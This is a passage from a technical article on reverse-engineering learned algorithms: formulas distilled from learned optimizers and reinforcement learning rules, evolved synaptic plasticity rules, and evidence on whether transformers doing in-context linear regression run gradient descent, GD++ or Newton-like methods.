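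The formulas are not unique either. For the digit problem, the search produced an equation full of hyperbolic functions, with an $R^2$ of 0.54. When Zheng and colleagues disallowed those functions, the search found an equation with simple squares and roots, with an $R^2$ of 0.53. Because the two fit almost equally well, the details of either are weak evidence about how the learned rule works.

When they trained the 2016 design on different problems, the formulas had quite different shapes. One version, trained on a small image classifier, closely resembles Adam. Leaving out two small terms, it is

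$$\Delta\theta_t \approx -0.02\,\frac{g_t + 0.4\,g_{t-1} + 0.2\,g_{t-2}}{\sqrt{g_t^2 + g_{t-1}^2 + g_{t-2}^2}}$$

ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 83.2% accuracy at sorting pictures into ten classes when trained with this rule. It reached 70.0% and 13.4% with the formulas distilled from the same design after training on the digit problem and the mathematical function, respectively.

The smaller LSTM with further inputs gave a much more consistent result. Whatever the training problem or random seed, its formula had the same shape:

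$$\Delta\theta_t = -\sum_{q}\sum_{\tau} W_{q,\tau}\,\gamma\tanh\!\left(\frac{q_{t-\tau}}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $q$ stands for each of three inputs: the gradient divided by its typical size, momentum divided in the same way, and a variant of this scaled momentum with adjustable exponents. The rule softly clips each input and takes a weighted sum over recent steps. The formulas reached 91.3% to 94.4% on the same image task without adjustment.

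As with Celo2, this is partly because programmers had already built much of the algorithm into the inputs. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect with "mapping complexity", the lowest complexity score of any formula that fits within a set error. It was about 183 for the 2016 LSTM, which takes only raw gradients as input, and 67 for the small LSTM with the richest inputs. So a formula can be short because the learned part is simple, even if the whole optimizer is not.

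Running the formula in place of the network is a better test than $R^2$. A formula that fits the recorded steps can still perform poorly in use, because its small errors change the gradients it receives next. The researchers distilled optimizers into formulas on one digit classifier and ran the formulas on a deeper one. Replacing the small LSTM with the richest inputs raised the loss from 0.08 to 0.09, well within the variation between runs. For a version of the 2016 design with improved outer-loop training, the loss rose from 0.19 to 0.33.

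They also took the formula from the small LSTM, retuned its coefficients on ResNet-50, and reached 95.4% accuracy, against 95.3% for the best of twelve settings of gradient descent with momentum. Retuning is useful for building an optimizer, but the retuned formula no longer describes the network it came from. In the same experiment, a formula with a complexity of 10 reached 93.5%, one of 100 reached 95.4%, and one of 200 reached only 12.0%, close to chance. Most of the performance came from a very simple rule, and the longest formula had probably overfitted the recorded data.

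### Distilling reinforcement learning algorithms

Researchers have trained networks to replace several parts of reinforcement learning algorithms, which train an agent using rewards. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested when symbolic distillation works for such networks. They used a standard symbolic regression program that can choose a formula based on both accuracy and simplicity, but they consistently got better reinforcement learning results by choosing whichever formula best matched the network's outputs, regardless of simplicity. The paper gives no figures for this comparison. The details that a simpler formula leaves out evidently matter to performance, at least until the formula starts to overfit.

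Distillation worked best on a network with few inputs, called Learned Policy Optimisation. The network replaces a penalty inside PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, that stops the agent's behaviour from changing too much in one update. The penalty depends on the ratio $r$, which is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and the advantage $A$, which is how much better the action turned out than expected. The distilled formula performed about as well as the network, but the printed version is hard to read because it contains nested minimums, tanh functions and constants with no obvious purpose.

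Some algebra makes it readable. For $r$ close to 1, the formula that the researchers obtained from training on a simulated four-legged robot reduces to

$$\text{penalty} \approx \frac{2\,(\log r)^2}{c(A)}$$

where $c$ is about 0.41 for an advantage of 0 and about 1.95 for an advantage of −2. PPO's own penalty is zero until $r$ has moved a set distance from 1, here 0.2. The learned one penalizes even small changes, but it is almost five times weaker for actions that turned out much worse than expected, so the agent can abandon those faster. The formula thus allows a specific claim about behaviour that someone could check against the network.

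With more inputs, distillation failed. Goldie and colleagues tried it on OPEN, a learned optimizer that receives 20 numbers about each weight, including the gradient, six momentum averages and the progress of training. The search settled on nearly constant formulas. After simplification, the one from the robot task is

$$\text{update} = -0.00041 - k \cdot \text{noise}$$

with $k$ between 0.00011 and 0.00014. The only other input left is the size of one slow momentum average, which shifts $k$ within that range. The current gradient does not appear at all, so the formula cannot be a usable optimizer, and in tests it performed disastrously. At least anyone who reads it can see why.

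The researchers did not try to distill recurrent networks with many inputs. With 20 inputs and a window of 20 steps, as Zheng and colleagues used, the search would have to handle about 400 variables, and the number of possible equations grows exponentially with equation length.

They also compared distillation with prompting a language model, o3-mini, to propose algorithms as code. They rated interpretability as bad for the original networks, medium for the distilled formulas, and good for the language model's proposals, because the proposed code comes with plain-language explanations while the distilled formulas contain many unexplained constants. These ratings are subjective, and the explanations give only the intended purpose of each line. The proposals are new algorithms, each developed from a hand-designed one, rather than descriptions of a trained network, so they belong to the second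 route.

### Searching among formulas from the start

The best-known optimizer found by search is Lion, from *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023). An evolutionary search modified short programs and tested each one by training small models. According to Goldie and colleagues, one run evaluated about 30,000 programs, even though the search started from hand-designed optimizers. Programs that did well on the small tasks often did not do well on large ones, so Chen and colleagues added steps to select among the programs and simplify the survivors. Lion's readable formula is therefore partly a result of these steps after the search.

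Lion mixes the current gradient with a running average of earlier gradients $m_t$, and then keeps only the sign of the result, as *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) describes. Including weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \alpha\lambda)\,\theta_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\beta m_t + (1-\beta)\,g_t\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay and $\beta$ sets the mixture. Apart from the decay, every weight moves by exactly $\alpha$ unless the mixture is zero. Lion has no need of Adam's running average of squared gradients, which saves memory.

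Researchers had Lion's formula before they could explain why it works. *Lion Secretly Solves a Constrained Optimization* notes that Lion combines elements of several known methods but fits no established theoretical category, and reinterprets it as minimizing the loss under a constraint. The formula shows where a constraint could come from. If a weight's magnitude is larger than $1/\lambda$, decay shrinks it by more than $\alpha$, while the sign term can push it back by at most $\alpha$, so the weight must shrink whatever the gradient is. Finding this took mathematical analysis, which was possible because the rule was explicit.

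The formula alone isn't enough to predict how well the optimizer will do on larger models either. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, warns that rules discovered on small tasks need especially careful testing at other scales. In one comparison on a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, Lion did worse than AdamW, with a validation loss of 0.920 bits per byte of text against 0.898.

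That comparison comes from *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which replaces random mutation with a team of language model agents. The first agent proposes hypotheses about what might improve an optimizer, and the second writes them as programs in a small special-purpose language. The third compiles and tests the programs, and the fourth reviews the results and decides what to try next. The language restricts programs to recognizable parts such as momentum, scaling and clipping, and the compiler rejects invalid combinations before any training.

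The best optimizer they found, RS-MR, applies to weight matrices and extends Muon. Its update is

$$U_t = s_t \odot a_t \odot \frac{\mathrm{polar}(\mathrm{rownorm}(m_t))}{d_t}$$

The numerator scales the rows of the momentum matrix to a common size and then orthogonalizes the result. The gates $s_t$ and $a_t$ each hold a number between 0 and 1 for every block of the matrix, and $\odot$ denotes block-by-block multiplication. A block's $s_t$ is high if its momentum has agreed with its gradients over recent steps, and its $a_t$ is high if the proposed update agrees with the current gradient. RS-MR reached 0.7984 bits per byte, against 0.8029 for Muon, and was ahead at every checkpoint.

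Li and colleagues describe the last factor, $d_t$, as damping that prevents excessively large updates. It is

$$d_t = 1 + 0.3\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{rms}(m_t^2)}{0.1}\right)$$

where rms is the root mean square and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Its argument is never negative, so $d_t$ always lies between 1.15 and 1.3. (A further limit on $d_t$ can only narrow this range.) The factor can therefore change the relative size of updates by at most 13%, and a slightly lower learning rate would do most of its work. The gates or the row normalization seem more likely to explain the improvement, but the main experiments compare complete optimizers, not versions with one part removed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical reason for the advantage over Muon remains open.

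### Formulas for synaptic rules

Local learning rules are a natural target for this kind of search, since they have few inputs. Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving to learn*, evolved formulas for networks of spiking neurons, which communicate through brief pulses as biological neurons do. In one task, a "student" neuron had to match the electrical potential of a "teacher" neuron. The known solution changes each weight by

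$$\Delta w = \eta\,(v - u)\,\bar{s}$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate, $v$ and $u$ are the potentials of teacher and student, and $\bar s$ is the smoothed input activity. It is a form of gradient descent. Two evolutionary runs found exactly this rule, and others found rules that perform about as well but look different, for example

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(v - u)\,\bar{s}\;\frac{2u - 1}{v}$$

In this task the two potentials are large and nearly equal, so the fraction is close to 2 and the rule is the known one with twice the learning rate. A second formula, with several more terms, reduces to the same thing. This equivalence depends on the task's conditions. If $v$ were close to zero, the fraction would become very large and the rule would behave very differently from the known one.

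In another task, the neuron received a reward $R$ of 1 for a correct response and −1 for an error. The standard rule was $\Delta w = \eta\,(R-1)\,E$, where $E$ records how the connection contributed to the neuron's recent activity. It changes weights only after errors. Evolution found a better one,

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(R - \bar{R}_{\text{abs}})\,E$$

where $\bar{R}_{\text{abs}}$ is a running average of the absolute size of the rewards. It raised the fitness score from 216 to 242.

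Jordan and colleagues could explain why. Every reward has an absolute size of 1, so this average works as a clock, starting at zero and climbing towards 1 however well the neuron performs. The neuron learns from both successes and errors at first, and later only from errors. From the formula, the researchers could also anticipate that such a rule might have trouble when the task changes, because the average would not reset.

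Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum (2023), in *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways*, started from ten candidate terms and used the outer loop to set their coefficients, rather than evolving free-form expressions. They wanted to address a known problem with backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a layered network. It sends errors backward through exact copies of the forward weights, which brains are not known to have. Sending errors back through fixed random connections is more biologically plausible, but the network then learns slowly. With 250 training images, presented one at a time, a five-layer network reached about 25% accuracy using random connections and about 70% using backpropagation.

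To keep the rule short, the researchers added a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the coefficients, which pushes unhelpful ones to zero. Three terms survived:

$$\Delta W = -a\,e_\ell\,y_{\ell-1}^\top - b\,e_\ell\,e_{\ell-1}^\top + c\,\big(y_\ell\,y_{\ell-1}^\top - y_\ell\,y_\ell^\top W\big)$$

Here $W$ connects layer $\ell-1$ to layer $\ell$, $y$ is a layer's activity, and $e$ is the error signal that reaches it. The first term is the usual gradient-like update. The second combines the errors of the two layers, and the third is Oja's rule, a classic variant of Hebbian learning that keeps the weights from growing without limit. With all three terms, accuracy came close to that of backpropagation.

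Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum then tested the second and third terms separately, each in combination with the first. The second term brings the random error signals closer to the true ones. In a linear network with random feedback weights $B$, the error of the lower layer is $B e_\ell$, so the term equals $e_\ell e_\ell^\top B^\top$. On average this is roughly proportional to $B^\top$, so the term can pull the forward weights towards a copy of the feedback weights. In a three-layer network, adding the term to every layer reduced the angle between the random and true signals in the last hidden layer from 82 to 28 degrees. The third term, Oja's rule, hardly changed these angles but still improved accuracy. It made the rows of the weight matrices more independent, so the earlier layers passed on more distinct features.

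### Dozens of small terms

Both of these studies produced formulas short enough to analyze by hand. Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026) use a larger set of candidate terms in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*. Each layer has its own loss function, a weighted sum of simple products of nearby quantities, and follows the gradient of that sum. An outer loop adjusts the sum's coefficients so that the whole network learns its task. In the main experiment, a layer has access to its own inputs, weights and outputs and those of the next layer, which gives 24 possible terms for the first layer, 40 for the second and 24 for the third.

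The task was deliberately small. The researchers kept only the middle row of 28 pixels from each handwritten digit and randomly flipped the sign of the row, which makes the problem impossible for a linear classifier. They found the rule using the digits 0 to 4 and tested it on the digits 5 to 9. For the first layer, the largest terms of the discovered loss are

$$\begin{aligned}\hat{L}_1 = 10^{-5}\big(&16.9\,\|W_1^\top Y_1\|^2 + 1.37\,\|W_1\|^2 \\ &- 15.6\,\|Y_1\|^2 - 15.6\,Y_1\!\cdot\! W_1X - 8.94\,\|W_1X\|^2 - 1.20\,\|X\|^2\|Y_1\|^2 \\ &- 1.48\,\|Y_2\|^2 - 1.48\,Y_2\!\cdot\! W_2Y_1\big)\end{aligned}$$

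where $X$ is the input, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the first two layers, and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are their outputs. Minimizing a term with a negative coefficient makes the quantity larger. The terms on the second line therefore encourage strong responses in the first layer, while those on the first line restrain them. The third line involves the second layer's weights and output. Perin and colleagues suggest that it lets the first layer adapt to what the second has learned, a partial substitute for the errors that backpropagation would send back.

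The first layer's loss contains no labels, so the layer gets information about the correct answers only through this indirect connection. The losses of the second and third layers include the labels, and their largest terms mostly reward agreement between the label and the network's output.

| Method for training the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation in all layers | 71% |
| First layer fixed to principal components | 68% |
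| Discovered rule | 67% |
| First layer fixed to independent components | 65% |
| First layer frozen at its random starting weights | 63% |

In the last four rows but one, the comparison is with a first layer that someone set in advance, and only the discovered rule trains all three layers without backpropagation. The rule recovers half of the gap between a frozen first layer and full backpropagation. But fixing the first layer to the principal components, the directions in which the inputs vary most, did slightly better, and the formula suggests a connection. If one treats $Y_1$ as fixed when computing the gradient, the three terms with the largest coefficients together change the weights in proportion to

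$$15.6\,Y_1X^\top - 33.8\,Y_1Y_1^\top W_1$$

This is Oja's rule with different coefficients. Since Oja's rule finds principal components, the first layer may be doing something similar, with the remaining terms as adjustments. Perin and colleagues did not test this interpretation, and it ignores how $Y_1$ depends on the weights.

Whether such a formula helps us understand the rule depends more on whether we can explain its coefficients than on how many terms it has. Momentum, written out in full, is a sum over every past gradient, but a single decay rate determines all the coefficients. Symmetry partly explains the coefficients in another experiment by Perin and colleagues, where the network saw two altered copies of each image. Terms that differed only in which copy came first had nearly identical coefficients, as the symmetry of the task requires. No similar principle explains the coefficients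 in the digit rule.

The researchers also printed only eight of the first layer's 24 possible terms, to keep the formula legible. They do not report how well a network learns from those eight terms alone. A term with a small coefficient can still matter if the quantity it multiplies is large, so the coefficients alone don't show which terms can be dropped. When the researchers doubled the width of the first layer, the rule worked only partially and became less stable, and the formula doesn't obviously explain why. The three-term rule of Shervani-Tabar and Rosenbaum is much better understood, if understanding a rule means being able to predict its behaviour after a change. The longer formula is closer to the compressed linear transformer of von Oswald and colleagues, which was also small and explicit but hard to interpret.

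### A rule that remains a neural network

The strongest learned rules so far have no short formula. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning rule that an outer loop discovered from the experience of many agents. The rule remains a neural network. One version, Disco57, scored 13.86 on Atari video games, averaged over the middle half of the results, and outperformed earlier hand-designed rules, according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). It also worked on games that were not used to discover it, and a later version trained on more varied environments was stronger.

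In standard reinforcement learning, a programmer decides what an agent should predict, usually its future reward. Here the outer loop determined what the predictions mean, so the researchers had to work out their meaning afterwards. Oh and colleagues report that the predictions capture important events in the moderately near future, such as the arrival of large rewards and changes in how random the agent's choices will be. This shows what information the rule uses, which would be hard to extract from a long list of coefficients. But the description does not specify how the network turns those predictions into an update, so nobody can yet replace the network with it and check whether agents still learn.

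## Do transformers trained on simple regression problems run gradient descent?

Learned optimizers and synaptic rules produce weight changes, which researchers can record and try to fit with a formula. A transformer that learns from its prompt changes no weights, so researchers have instead trained small transformers on problems for which they can write down the plausible algorithms in full and compare each with the model. The usual problem is linear regression. A prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w^\top x_i$, followed by a query input whose $y$ the model must predict. The hidden weights $w$ are new in every prompt, so the model has to infer them from the pairs. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) introduced a widely used version with 20-dimensional inputs and weights drawn from a normal distribution.

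A single layer of linear attention trained on simple regression problems runs gradient descent almost exactly. Deeper models improve faster than plain gradient descent could, and researchers have proposed several competing descriptions of what they do instead.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose the prompt contains the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the query input is 3. The model to fit is $y = wx$, and the loss is half the summed squared error:

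$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dw} = \sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-(2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = -10$. With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent raises the weight to 1.0, so the prediction for the query is 3.0.

Linear attention can reach the same prediction without computing $w$. Let the key of each example be its $x$, let the value be its $y$, and let the output matrix multiply the result by 0.1. The head then adds up the values in proportion to how well each key matches the query:

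$$0.1 \times \big[\,2 \cdot (1 \cdot 3) + 4 \cdot (2 \cdot 3)\,\big] = 0.1 \times (6 + 24) = 3.0$$

Gradient descent adds up the products $y_i x_i$ and then multiplies by the query, while attention multiplies by the query first and then adds. Both orders give the same result for any set of examples.

The second step needs the errors left after the first. The attention layer can compute them because it updates every token, not just the query. It subtracts the current prediction from each example's $y$, which turns 2 into 1 and 4 into 2. A second layer with the same weights then adds $0.1 \times (1 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 6) = 1.5$, for a total of 4.5. Gradient descent also predicts 4.5, since its second step raises the weight to 1.5. The least-squares solution, which minimizes the summed squared error, has a weight of 2 and predicts 6, and each step in this example halves the remaining distance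 to it.

Von Oswald and colleagues set out this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, which assumes that each token contains both the $x$ and the $y$ of an example. At about the same time, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that several transformer layers in sequence can perform one gradient step. The single-layer version is simple enough to look for in trained weights.

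One gradient step from zero, however, is just a sum of the labels, weighted by how similar each example is to the query, which statisticians would call kernel smoothing. Describing the model as running gradient descent adds something to this only from the second step, when the model has to correct its own errors.

### What training finds in a single layer

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. To test whether it does, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples and ten input dimensions. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using a step size tuned on 10,000 problems. On another 10,000 problems, they measured how far apart the two predictions were and how each prediction responded to small changes in the query. The second measure reveals the weights a linear predictor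 implicitly uses. The layer and gradient descent agreed almost perfectly on both measures.

They then compared the weights directly. After they corrected one arbitrary scale factor, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones. A layer that averaged the two sets of weights had the same loss as either one. This is a demanding test, because averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same thing in different ways usually produces one that performs badly.

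The researchers also applied the trained layer to its own output up to 50 times, which it had not done in training. With full-size updates, both the layer and gradient descent with its tuned step size quickly diverged. When the researchers scaled both updates down to 75% of their size, the two losses fell together. This shared failure is better evidence that the layer runs gradient descent than agreement on ordinary problems.

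Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that one linear attention layer reaches its lowest possible training loss when it performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent. Zhang and co-workers later proved that training converges to this optimum. In the example above, a step size of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would have reached the correct answer of 6 in one step, because 0.2 is the inverse of $1^2 + 2^2$. With many input dimensions, each direction needs its own step size, and the preconditioner is the matrix that provides them.

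For prompts with $n$ examples, the optimal step size in a direction where the inputs have variance $\lambda_i$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

For 20 examples in five dimensions, with variances of 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, the formula gives step sizes of about 0.8 in the directions with the most variance and 4.3 in the one with the least. Inverting the variances would give 1 and 16. The second term in the denominator makes the optimal layer's steps smaller than this when there are few examples. If all the variances are equal, every direction gets the same step size and the result is plain gradient descent, so the two descriptions don't conflict for a single layer. The preconditioner is part of the trained weights, so it reflects the typical prompt and cannot adapt to an unusual one.

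### Several linear layers

With two or more linear layers, the models in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant that the researchers called GD++ described them much better. In each layer, it takes a gradient step and also transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

where the columns of $X$ are the inputs in the prompt and $\gamma$ is a small number. The transformation helps because gradient descent has trouble when inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The step size must be small enough for the direction with the most variation, and then the others are learned slowly. The usual measure of this problem is the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$.

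GD++ changes each eigenvalue $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. In prompts with 25 examples, the eigenvalues ranged from 0.097 to 7.7 across 10,000 problems, a ratio of about 80. The trained model had $\gamma = 0.099$, which shrinks the largest eigenvalue to 0.43 and hardly changes the smallest. Eigenvalues from the middle of the range become the largest, at about 1.5, so the ratio falls to about 16. Condition numbers grow rapidly when $\gamma$ is only slightly above 0.1, so the trained value is close to the limit of what works.

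GD++ matched both the behaviour and the weights of a model that used the same layer twice, and averaging the trained and constructed weights still worked. For a model with five different layers, the researchers had to fit a step size and a value of $\gamma$ for each layer. The behaviour then matched almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss. The researchers suspected that rescaling in one layer can compensate for rescaling in another, and left a better correction to future work.

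Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer linear models on inputs with unequal variances. In every layer, the weights converged to the inverse of the input covariance, up to a scale factor, while their distance from plain gradient descent stayed constant during training. However, the researchers had fixed many of the weights at zero, and any model of that form performs some kind of preconditioned gradient descent. The experiment therefore shows which preconditioner training produces, but not that an unrestricted model would learn this type of algorithm. Under a looser restriction that also let the layers transform the inputs, the models transformed them as GD++ does. Their gradient steps also grew from layer to layer, which makes sense if each layer leaves the problem better conditioned for the next. The theory is weaker for these deeper models than for one layer. It shows that the training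 loss is flat at such solutions, but not that they have the lowest loss.

A looped transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly, is easier to analyze. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proved that the best looped linear model of a similarly restricted form takes one preconditioned gradient step per loop, with a preconditioner close to the inverse covariance of the inputs. It also proved that, for inputs with equal variances, an idealized form of training comes close to this solution. The guarantees require very long prompts. Taken literally, the first theorem requires more than 650 million examples in the prompt for ten dimensions and two loops. In experiments, though, the weights nearly reached the predicted values even with fewer examples than dimensions.

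In their most informative experiment, the researchers changed the number of loops after training. Models trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more, including on inputs with a different covariance. A model that had learned only a good two-step shortcut would not be expected to improve on the third step, so this is good evidence that the repeated layer is one step of a general iterative method.

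### From regression pairs to sequences

All these models were trained on regression problems and received the examples as ready-made pairs. Language models receive one token at a time and learn to predict the next. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues moved closer to that setting by training transformers to predict the next vector in a sequence. Each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus noise. The matrix stayed fixed within a sequence, and each new sequence used a new random one.

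Within such a sequence, every two neighbouring observations form a training example, with the earlier one as the input and the later one as the target. Each token contains only one observation, so the model must first combine the two. The researchers found that the first attention layer does this. In a standard seven-layer model, this layer attended to the current and previous positions regardless of their content, and a linear probe on its output at position 50 could recover observation 49 almost perfectly. In a harder task that hid part of the system's state, where one previous observation is not enough for a good prediction, the probe could recover observations 46 to 49.

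The same copying step is the first half of an induction head. Von Oswald and colleagues had earlier seen signs of it in a two-layer model that received $x$ and $y$ in separate tokens. The model matched one gradient step rather than two, as expected if the first layer were used for copying. That layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token just before the loss dropped.

Two theoretical results describe what later layers could do with the pairs. Proposition 1 extends the construction for regression to sequences. One linear layer can take a gradient step on

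$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

where $s_t$ is the observation at position $t$ and $\Phi$ is the matrix that the model implicitly fits. It does this for all positions at once. Stacking such layers doesn't give ordinary gradient descent, because each position has access only to earlier ones. After the first layer, the remaining error at position 10 reflects a fit to about ten observations, and the one at position 40 reflects a fit to about forty. The second layer would have to combine errors from different fits, which makes the algorithm biased and slower.

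Proposition 2 avoids this by changing the current input and leaving the stored pairs alone. In the example with the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), dividing the query by $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ gives 0.6. One attention step of size 1 then gives the exact answer:

$$2 \cdot (1 \cdot 0.6) + 4 \cdot (2 \cdot 0.6) = 6$$

With vectors, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix, and the preconditioned input is

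$$\big(S_{t-1}S_{t-1}^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\big)^{-1} s_t$$

Here the columns of $S_{t-1}$ are the earlier observations, and $1/\lambda$ is a small constant that discourages large weights. Linear attention cannot invert a matrix directly, but it can approximate the result over several layers. In the example, one can start from $z = 0$ and repeatedly replace $z$ with $z + 0.1\,(3 - 5z)$. This gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.525, approaching 0.6. The paper's version adds a term similar to momentum, which speeds up convergence.

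Stopping after one, two or three rounds and then taking the attention step gives predictions of 3.0, 4.5 and 5.25, exactly the same as one, two and three steps of gradient descent. The basic form of Proposition 2 refines the query, while ordinary gradient descent refines the fit. Because they produce identical outputs on a regression problem, telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model.

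For a single linear layer trained on sequences, Proposition 1 fit the outputs perfectly once the researchers allowed for a learned step size and a learned starting value of $\Phi$. Models with six linear layers were harder to interpret. The researchers could compress each head from 3,200 parameters to 16 because the weight matrices consisted of blocks close to multiples of the identity matrix, which let them replace each block with a single average. A model with weights halfway between the original and compressed ones also performed as well as the original. Most of the detail in the weights is therefore irrelevant, but the researchers could not identify the algorithm from the few numbers that remained.

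Von Oswald and colleagues instead probed for the next observation and the preconditioned input. The next observation became easier to decode from layer to layer. The preconditioned input, which is used in Proposition 2 but not in plain gradient descent, also became easier to decode at later layers and with more context. The researchers concluded that the model reduces its error and improves the conditioning of the problem at the same time, as GD++ does. The probe for the preconditioned input is the more specific evidence, but it is still only correlational.

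### How fast the error falls with depth

Standard transformers have softmax attention and MLP layers, so researchers cannot expect to recognize an algorithm from their weights. Akyürek and colleagues compared a 16-layer model's predictions on eight-dimensional regression with those of textbook methods. The model's predictions differed from those of least squares by a squared error of less than 0.01 for almost any number of examples, and agreed considerably less well with those of nearest-neighbour methods or a single gradient step. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the model agreed with the least-squares solution that has the smallest weights.

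When the researchers added noise to the labels, the best method changed from least squares to ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights. The ideal strength of the penalty is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the hidden weights. At every noise level tested, ridge regression matched the model best when the penalty had this ideal strength.

These results show what answer the model reaches, but not how it computes that answer. Gradient descent starting from zero eventually reaches the same smallest-weight solution, but so do faster methods. Any model trained well enough should approach the best possible predictor.

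Smaller models gave some evidence of how transformers solve these problems. A one-layer model was closest to one gradient step, although the match was poor in absolute terms. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes for two intermediate quantities in a model for four-dimensional problems: the sum of the products $x_i y_i$, which is 10 in the example above, and the least-squares weight vector. The sum became readable around layer 7 and the weights around layer 12. This order is expected, but it doesn't distinguish gradient descent from direct solution methods, because both compute the sum first. Nonlinear probes also worked better than linear ones, which means that the model doesn't store these quantities as the constructions do, and leaves open whether the probes did part of the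 calculation.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, looked instead at how quickly the error falls from one layer to the next. They argued that the model is much closer to a second-order method, one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Their main candidate was iterative Newton, which repeatedly improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S = X^\top X$ (here the rows of $X$ are the inputs):

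$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y$$

In the two-point example, $S = 5$ and $X^\top y = 10$. Starting from $M = 0.1$, which gives the same prediction as one gradient step, the two methods proceed as follows.

| Further updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 1 | 4.500 | 4.500 |
| 2 | 5.250 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 4 | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

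Gradient descent halves the remaining error with each update. Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the correct answer, so an error of 1/2 falls to 1/4, 1/16 and then 1/256. Gradient descent needs seven updates to match those three, and the number it needs grows exponentially with the number of Newton updates.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 20-dimensional regression problems with up to 40 examples. To get a prediction from every layer, they froze the model and trained a new readout for each. They found how many Newton iterations or gradient steps best matched each layer's errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially with depth, and some layers were equivalent to hundreds of steps.

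In another experiment, the inputs varied 100 times as much in half of the directions as in the other half, and the directions were different in every prompt. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps to converge. The transformer performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for inputs with equal variances. This is evidence against plain gradient descent and also against gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner, because no single preconditioning matrix suits every prompt. The model must somehow be using the curvature of each problem.

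It doesn't follow that the model runs Newton's method. BFGS, another second-order method, showed the same steady relationship with depth, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some method of this kind. They proved that a transformer can perform $k$ Newton iterations with $k + 8$ layers, but 12 layers would then allow only four iterations, far fewer than the 21 that the trained model matched. The proof also uses a different form of attention. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives constructions in which two layers of linear attention suffice for one Newton step of matrix inversion. Both papers show that transformers can implement second-order methods, but their constructions don't describe what the trained model does.

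The gap between the gradient descent and Newton's method explanations is also smaller than it first appeared. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers an explanation for why transformers resemble second-order methods on linear data, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper that a variant of gradient descent can achieve the same convergence rate. This is because each layer of GD++ transforms inputs that earlier layers have already transformed, so the highest power of the data matrix grows exponentially with depth. The same happens in Newton's method, whereas in plain gradient descent the highest power grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

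| Candidate | Error as depth increases | Adapts to the curvature of each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Falls by a constant factor at best | No |
| Gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner | Falls by a constant factor, often a better one | No |
| GD++ | Falls faster and faster | Yes |
| Iterative Newton | Falls faster and faster | Yes |

The measurements of depth and conditioning rule out the first two candidates for the 12-layer model. They can't show whether the model runs GD++, Newton's method, or an algorithm that no one has described yet.

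### What the softmax changes

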